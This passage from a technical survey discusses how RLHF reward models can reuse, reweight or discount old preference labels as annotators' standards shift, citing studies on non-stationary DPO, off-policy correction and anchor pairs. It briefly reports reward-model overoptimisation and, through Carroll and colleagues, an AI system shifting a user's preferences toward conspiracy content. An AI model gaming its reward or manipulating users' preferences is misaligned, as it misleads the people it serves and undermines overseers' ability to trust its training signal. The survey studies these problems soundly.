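After each new round of labels, developers can train the next reward model on the new labels alone, on all the labels so far, or on a sample drawn from every round but no larger than a single round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares these options over four rounds, with 1,000 instructions per round and a small, 410-million-parameter policy. Keeping all the labels worked best, particularly at a KL divergence of 50 to 200 from the starting model. Sampling across rounds did slightly better than using only the newest labels. Beyond a divergence of about 200, policies trained for a single round collapsed to negative true scores, but policies trained with any of the three multi-round options kept positive scores.

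By the fourth round, the reward model that kept all its labels had four times as many as the others, which probably explains most of its lead. A fixed reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for the annotators and produced both the labels and the "true" scores. It would label a given pair the same way in every round, so the old labels couldn't go out of date. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm keeping old labels does when annotators change their standard.

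Nie and colleagues trained reward models on human labels, and accuracy across all batches rose from 65.2% to 74.6% as they added newer batches. But training on every batch should improve accuracy on a test set drawn from every batch, whether or not the labelers' standard changed.

Suppose developers want to know how much annotators currently favour wordy answers over brief ones. They have four equal rounds of labels, and the annotators' standard shifted just before the last round. Pooling all four rounds halves the random error compared with using the last round alone, but three-quarters of the pooled labels follow the old standard. The last column gives the shift from an even split at which pooling becomes less accurate than using only the last round.

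| Labels per round | Standard error of the lead, last round only | Standard error, all four rounds | Shift at which pooling becomes worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 50% to 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 50% to 52% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 50% to 50.6% |

Old labels for a rare kind of comparison are worth keeping unless the standard has changed a lot. But if a quality varies in almost every pair, as length does, even a small change in the standard can make the old labels do more harm than good.

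### Adapting old labels to a new policy

Fresh labels are expensive, so some methods try to get more out of the old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the point that a reward model too simple to match human judgement exactly must make errors somewhere. It will fit the old policy's responses best and may be badly wrong about the new policy's. They retrain it on the same labels but give each pair a weight:

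weight = [π_new(chosen) · π_new(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) · π_old(rejected)]

If the old policy generated each of two responses 10% of the time and the new policy generates each 30% of the time, the pair counts nine times as much.

The full version of this ratio also includes the chance that annotators would give the label now, divided by the chance that they would have given it then. Ackermann and colleagues cancel these two terms because they assume the chances are equal, but the chances differ when the annotators' standard changes. For the loss-averse annotator, the chance of choosing the wordy response A over the brief response B fell from 88% to 12% when the model changed. Each old label for A would need to be weighted by a further factor of 0.14, and each old label for B by about 7. Developers could learn those factors only by collecting new labels, which the method is meant to avoid.

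The table shows how often each trained model's response beat a reference response. The standard method is reinforcement learning on an uncorrected reward model, and the corrected method has three training stages.

| Task and model | Standard method | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
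| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

In one run, a fixed scoring model supplied the training labels and judged the results. In another, GPT-4.1 nano did both, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Neither judge's standard could change in response to the policy.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights. To keep the weights from varying too much, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which brings even a weight of one million down to 1.014. They also changed the penalty for drifting so that it measured distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. In single runs on the summary task, the standard method won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. The new penalty without any reweighting reached 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement.

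Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, reuse labels from one domain in another by training the reward model to represent text from both domains similarly. Their method, DIAL, uses labelled pairs from the first domain and unlabelled text from the second. One part of the network, the critic, learns to tell the domains apart from the network's internal representation of each text. The rest of the network learns representations that prevent the critic from doing this but still predict the labels. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% in transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% in transfer from formal text to messy internet posts. With only ten labelled examples from a safety dataset, accuracy on the rest of that dataset rose from 84.5% to 92.0%.

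Developers could treat an early and a late policy's responses as two domains, although Wu and Choudhury did not try this. Their proof that labels transfer assumes one true reward function for both domains. The approach would also remove information about which policy wrote a response, which a reward model might need to represent two standards. Removing it is risky even with a fixed standard, because if the representations of early and late responses had exactly the same distribution, their average scores would be equal even if the late responses were much better.

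A third approach generates new labels without annotators. Shi, Huang and colleagues' *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) trains the reward model to score the new policy's response above the old policy's response to the same prompt. The method drops pairs where the existing reward model scores the old response much higher. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated rounds of DPO. But the method assumes that each update is an improvement. If a policy became wordier while annotators came to value brevity more, these labels would train the reward model against the annotators' current preferences.

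### Discounting old labels

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the standard itself move. They use a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward depends on the time *t* of the label:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ at time t) = σ(r(x, y₁, t) − r(x, y₂, t))

Their method, non-stationary DPO, estimates only the reward at the present time, T. It multiplies each label's term in the DPO loss by γ^(T − t − 1), where t is the time of the label and γ is slightly below one. With γ at 0.95, the newest labels have a weight of 1, labels ten steps older have 0.60, and labels fifty steps older have 0.08.

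The researchers tested non-stationary DPO on drift that they created. In one experiment, they spread 10,000 pairs over 100 time steps. One scoring model labelled the early pairs, and a different one labelled the later pairs and the test set. When the switch came late and the two models disagreed about most pairs, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences, and non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. In another experiment, answers to opinion questions shifted gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO scored above 60%, compared with around 55% for the methods that ignore time.

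These experiments show that discounting works when preferences have changed and the newest ones are the right target, but not that annotators' preferences change this way. The simulated changes were very large. Son and colleagues note that DPO kept up when the two scoring models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. Even 70% is far more disagreement than anyone has found between rounds of human labelling. *ARF-RLHF* (2025), which presents a scorer that adapts during training, also relies on artificial drift, switching to new data every 500 steps.

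Developers also have to choose γ. In a third experiment, on helpfulness and safety, the researchers set it with a formula that uses the date of the change, which developers would not normally know. Their theoretical analysis recommends

γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T))

where B is an upper limit on the total drift, d is the number of features in the reward and T is the number of time steps. If B is zero, γ is one and all labels count equally. Allowing for drift also weakens the guarantee. The bound on the policy's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, whereas standard bounds without drift shrink with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many labels instead of four times as many.

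If the standard never moved, discounting old labels throws away valid evidence. With 100 equal time steps and γ at 0.95, the weighted labels are only as informative as about 39 steps of equally weighted ones, so the standard error is about 60% larger. Son and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in a test without drift, but the test used only one dataset, with thousands of labels. Discounting would reduce accuracy more for rare comparisons. Old labels may also be the only ones that cover mistakes the policy no longer makes. If the basil policy stopped giving vague answers in spring, a reward model that has largely discounted the spring labels may no longer score vagueness reliably, and a later policy could start giving vague answers again.

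Time is also only a proxy for the policy version. Two teams might label pairs on the same day after months of reading outputs from different models, and discounting by date would treat their labels as equally current. If developers abandoned a new checkpoint and returned to the previous one, the older labels might become the relevant ones again. The method would also adapt to a change caused by new instructions or new staff just as it would to one caused by the policy.

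### Recording what the annotator had been reading

Developers can distinguish these causes by storing more with each label: the date, the annotator, the version of the instructions, the policy that wrote each response, and the policy whose outputs the annotator had recently been reading. The last two can differ, for example when an annotator who works with the newest model relabels an archived pair. Policy-labeled preference learning and RePO use the policy that wrote the text, but the policy the annotator was used to is the one that matters for a changed standard.

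The reward model, like a pairwise preference model, can then take this policy version, *v*, as an extra input. One way to do this is to split the score into a shared part and an adjustment:

r(x, y, v) = s(x, y) + d_v(x, y)

A penalty on large adjustments keeps d_v near zero unless fitting the labels requires larger values, so all rounds contribute to the shared part. If annotators gave A a lead of 2 under one model and B a lead of 2 under another, a lightly penalised model could learn a shared lead of about zero and adjustments close to 2 and −2.

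Adding a tag to the data may not be enough. Son and colleagues wrote the time step into each prompt, but this did not meaningfully help DPO. They tested on a time step that was not in the training data, so the model may have had no good way to interpret it. A few policy versions with many labels each might be easier to learn, but the model would have the same problem with any new version that had no labels yet.

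*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) suggests a way to avoid retraining the model each time the labels change. The model infers the current reward from a few labelled comparisons in its input, so a developer could supply recent labels from annotators who work with the new policy.

### Repeating the same pairs

Developers can distinguish a change in annotators' standards from a change in the responses by having them relabel the same set of pairs, called anchor pairs, in every round.

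*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study moral choices. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They made 60 comparisons per session, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their characteristics to make these pairs harder to recognise. Among the 404 people who completed three to five sessions, responses differed from a person's usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. People were most consistent when nearly every characteristic favoured the same patient.

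The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12, p < 0.001). No policy was changing during this study, so a change in the labels on anchor pairs would not by itself show that the policy caused it.

Showing an annotator the same pair twice in a session, as Keswani and colleagues did, gives an estimate of ordinary noise. The table shows how often two labels from the same annotator would differ, given the chance of choosing response A in each session.

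| Chance of choosing A, first and second session | Labels differ within a session, on average | Labels differ between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, then 80% | 32% | 32% |
| 80%, then 60% | 40% | 44% |
| 80%, then 20% | 32% | 68% |

The extra disagreement between sessions equals the square of the change in the choice rate, so a drop of 20 percentage points adds only 4 points of disagreement. Comparing the choice rates directly is much more sensitive. Counting disagreements is still useful when some annotators move towards A and others towards B, because the average choice rate could then stay the same.

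Relabeling the same anchor pairs in every round would add little work. Three hundred pairs would have made up 5% of Llama 2's first weekly batch and 0.1% of its last. The main practical difficulty is that annotators may remember a text and repeat their earlier choice. Developers could reduce this by using a larger set and rotating the pairs among annotators, so that each person rarely sees the same pair twice but the group still labels every pair each round.

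Developers could then use the results to decide what to do with the old labels. If choice rates on the anchors stay the same, they have good reason to pool the labels from every round. If annotators instead favour brief answers over wordy ones by 0.5 more than they did in spring, developers could keep the spring labels but add 0.5 to the wordy answer's lead when the reward model predicts those labels. The reward model would then learn the current standard from both sets. This relies on the anchors being typical of other pairs, so they should include the trade-offs that developers care about most.

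### Which version's standard should the policy follow?

When a reward model can represent several standards, developers still have to choose how to produce the one score per response that the policy needs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar problem, in which an AI system can change its users' preferences. In the paper's example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but he will want more if the system shows him enough of them. Whether the system should show them depends on whether his earlier or later preferences count. The researchers compare eight objectives and find that each either risks encouraging undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Similarly, a policy's outputs may shape the annotators' standard used to train the next policy.

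The case for using the latest standard is that annotators have by then seen better answers, noticed new kinds of mistakes and had time to think about what they want. For example, the dietitians and teachers who wrote criteria before reading any model outputs did not think to mention formatting. Non-stationary DPO uses the latest standard by default.

But the latest standard may partly reflect the current policy's habits. If each new policy adopts the style annotators last preferred, loss-averse annotators will keep the first policy's trade-off indefinitely, while annotators who watch for the policy's usual fault will make it alternate between brevity and accuracy. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodically retraining the reward model does not necessarily prevent lock-in, because a person whose preferences have changed may ask for more of the same.

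The **earliest** standard predates any influence from later policies, and it gives developers a fixed target for measuring progress. However, it is not neutral, because the first annotators were used to the first policy. In spring, the annotator was glad to see any detail and overlooked the cold windowsill. Following that standard indefinitely would also preserve the early annotators' mistakes. A developer who prefers a version in between could adapt non-stationary DPO by discounting labels by their distance from a chosen date, in both directions, as Son and colleagues suggest.

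An average makes sense if each version shifts annotators slightly away from a stable view, in directions that tend to cancel. It would also dampen the switching back and forth. But if annotators have really changed their minds, the average represents a view that nobody ever held. Developers should at least choose the weights deliberately, rather than let the size of each round determine them.

Developers could avoid choosing a single version by accepting a new policy only if it scores at least as high as the old one by every version's standard. This is close to what Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability, except that theirs compares a system with doing nothing. A policy that corrected the advice about the windowsill and changed nothing else would pass. One that gave up some accuracy for brevity would probably fail, because the standards differ on that trade. The rule is safe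 but could block many useful changes.

If the annotators stand in for the designers, the designers can relabel the disputed anchor pairs themselves and use whichever standard fits their answers. If the annotators have authority of their own, the reason their labels changed matters, and their choices alone may not reveal it. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. The researchers recommend asking people for their reasons, but people in Wu's choice-blindness experiment readily defended choices they had not made. It may be more reliable to show annotators both responses again, tell them they gave conflicting labels, and ask them to choose again when they are rested.
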